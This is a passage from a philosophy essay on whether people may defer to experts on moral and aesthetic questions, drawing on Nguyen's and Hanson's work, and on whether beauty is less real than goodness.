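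The knave remains a difficulty, since he can accept all of this and still not care. Railton allows that moral requirements may apply to someone who has no reason to obey them, and he expects some readers to complain that his realism doesn't make morality serious enough. That complaint seems fair if a moral theory has to motivate everyone who understands it, but less so if the theory only has to establish what the maid is entitled to.

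### Deferring to experts

Suppose a museum visitor has admired forty of Monet's late water-lily paintings, and a friend asks her about another, which she hasn't seen. It would seem odd for her to call it a melancholy masterpiece, even though she would probably be right. It would seem equally odd for her to present a critic's verdict as her own.

Nguyen argues that the visitor could learn the truth about the painting in either of these ways, and that people avoid them because appreciating art is something like a game. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi, because she wants to get there by running. The visitor likewise tries to judge the painting correctly, but the value of trying lies in looking and interpreting for herself. She would miss that value if she simply adopted the critic's answer.

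Nguyen's evidence is that people drop the rule when they mainly want the answer. School boards ask literary experts which novels to teach, art historians rely on one another, and an actor may follow a director's instruction without seeing how the scene will work. This behaviour would make little sense if nobody could learn about beauty from other people. Nguyen suspects that the rule is modern and belongs to one Western tradition, so he doesn't claim that everyone must follow it.

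Nguyen contrasts art with science, where we constantly trust experts. In morals, we sometimes defer to others and sometimes don't. A man who gives up eating octopus only because a philosopher told him to seems to be missing something, and Hanson notes that many philosophers deny that testimony can give us moral or aesthetic knowledge. But Nguyen's explanation doesn't apply to morals. If an experienced nurse says that a silent patient is in pain, and a trainee ignores her because he values working such things out for himself, the patient suffers for it.

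There are better reasons to hesitate before deferring to others on moral questions. Moral experts are hard to identify, partly because people can vouch for one another's expertise without having any, as courtiers would on questions of rank. Someone who has only copied a verdict may also not know what to do when the next case is slightly different. These are reasons to question an adviser closely, but they don't justify ignoring her.

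A person might weigh moral advice from her idealized self by comparing expected losses. Suppose a cook boils lobsters alive, and her idealized self tells her that this causes terrible suffering. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the advice is right. If the suffering would count as a loss of 100 and giving up lobster as a loss of 5, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is greater than 5. By this calculation, she should stop, even though she thinks the advice is probably wrong.

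Now suppose an adviser tells her that something she has always avoided as cruel is harmless, and she gives this a 70 percent chance of being true. She would gain 5 by taking it up, but the 30 percent chance of losing 100 is again an expected loss of 30. She should refuse, even though the adviser is probably right.

This makes some sense of Hume's refusal to enter into vicious sentiments, because the ancient poets were in effect offering him a permission. The slave-owner who uses Hume's words, by contrast, is rejecting a warning. The distinction between permissions and warnings is only a rough guide, since heeding a warning can also hurt people. Joad warns Josabet about an enemy of their faith, and a believer who acted on such warnings might persecute his neighbours. Nobody needs to weigh such harms when a critic recommends a wine, because the worst likely result is that the drinker doesn't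 enjoy it.

### Is beauty less real than goodness?

Many philosophers think morals and taste also differ more deeply, because moral facts hold whatever anyone feels while beauty depends on our responses. One version of this view, which Hanson examines and calls the asymmetry claim, is that moral realism is more defensible than aesthetic realism.

She uses "realism" in a strict sense, in which a moral realist holds that slavery would be wrong even if ideal observers approved of it, and an aesthetic realist holds that Venice would be beautiful even if they took no pleasure in it. On both views, the observers can at best detect the facts. Philosophers of art often use the word more loosely, to include theories on which beauty is a power to please suitable judges, so two self-described realists may disagree about whether such judges make things beautiful.

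If the asymmetry claim is true, the judgments of idealized critics might help make a wine good, while idealized moral judges could only discover what is right. Hanson considers five arguments for the claim and rejects them all.

According to the first argument, beauty depends on colours and sounds, which depend on minds. She grants for the sake of argument that colours and sounds depend on minds, but replies that wrongness does too, in a similar way. A sharp remark may be wrong because it hurt someone's feelings, and moral realists accept that. They deny only that it is wrong because people disapprove of it. Colours seem to contribute to a painting's beauty much as hurt feelings contribute to a remark's wrongness, so the fact that colours depend on minds gives no special reason to doubt that beauty is real.

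The second argument is that beauty consists in giving pleasure to certain observers. Hanson answers that this assumes aesthetic realism is false and so can't be used to refute it. A realist can agree that beautiful things usually please us but deny that their beauty consists in pleasing us.

The other three arguments try to show that judging beauty requires feeling in a way that moral judgement doesn't. One starts from descriptions. If you tell me accurately what your friend Betty did, I may be able to judge that she acted wrongly. But if you tell me that an impressionist painting has lots of blue and three figures outdoors, I can't judge that it is beautiful. Hanson's explanation is that a judge has to know the relevant features, and that words convey what people do better than how things look. Photographs convey how things look better than what people do, so a photograph of Betty tripping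 someone up may not show whether she meant to. This explanation doesn't depend on feeling, and people often feel outrage at events they have only read about.

Another argument is that you must see a tower for yourself to judge whether it is beautiful. Hanson replies that a photograph will often do, and that a musician can judge a piece from its score. Many people also find beauty in proofs and chess moves, where there may be nothing to see or hear. If acquaintance with something only means knowing the features that matter, moral judges need it too.

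The last argument is that people can apply principles to moral questions but not to beauty. Hanson thinks this may well be a real difference, though Hume believed that people often need to reason a lot about fine art before they feel the proper sentiment (*The Concept of the Aesthetic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that beauty depends on feeling. People recognise a friend's face without applying principles, yet whose face it is doesn't depend on how they feel.

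Her replies remove some popular reasons for treating ethics and aesthetics differently, but they don't prove that beauty is independent of us. As she says, someone persuaded by them could take aesthetic realism more seriously or moral realism less seriously. On the second option, anyone who thinks trained critics help determine what is beautiful would need a new reason to deny that trained moral judges help determine what is right.

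A defender of the asymmetry claim might add lasting disagreement to her five arguments. If sound critics can differ blamelessly over Ovid and Tacitus, perhaps the merit of a poem depends partly on the reader's temperament. But those critics differ over which author they love, and they can have different favourites even if there is a single truth about how good each poem is.

Hanson suspects that people find the asymmetry claim attractive because getting morals right matters more than getting beauty right. She agrees that morals matter more, but importance is a poor guide to whether something depends on our attitudes. The number of paper clips in her desk drawer hardly matters, yet nobody thinks it depends on anyone's attitudes.
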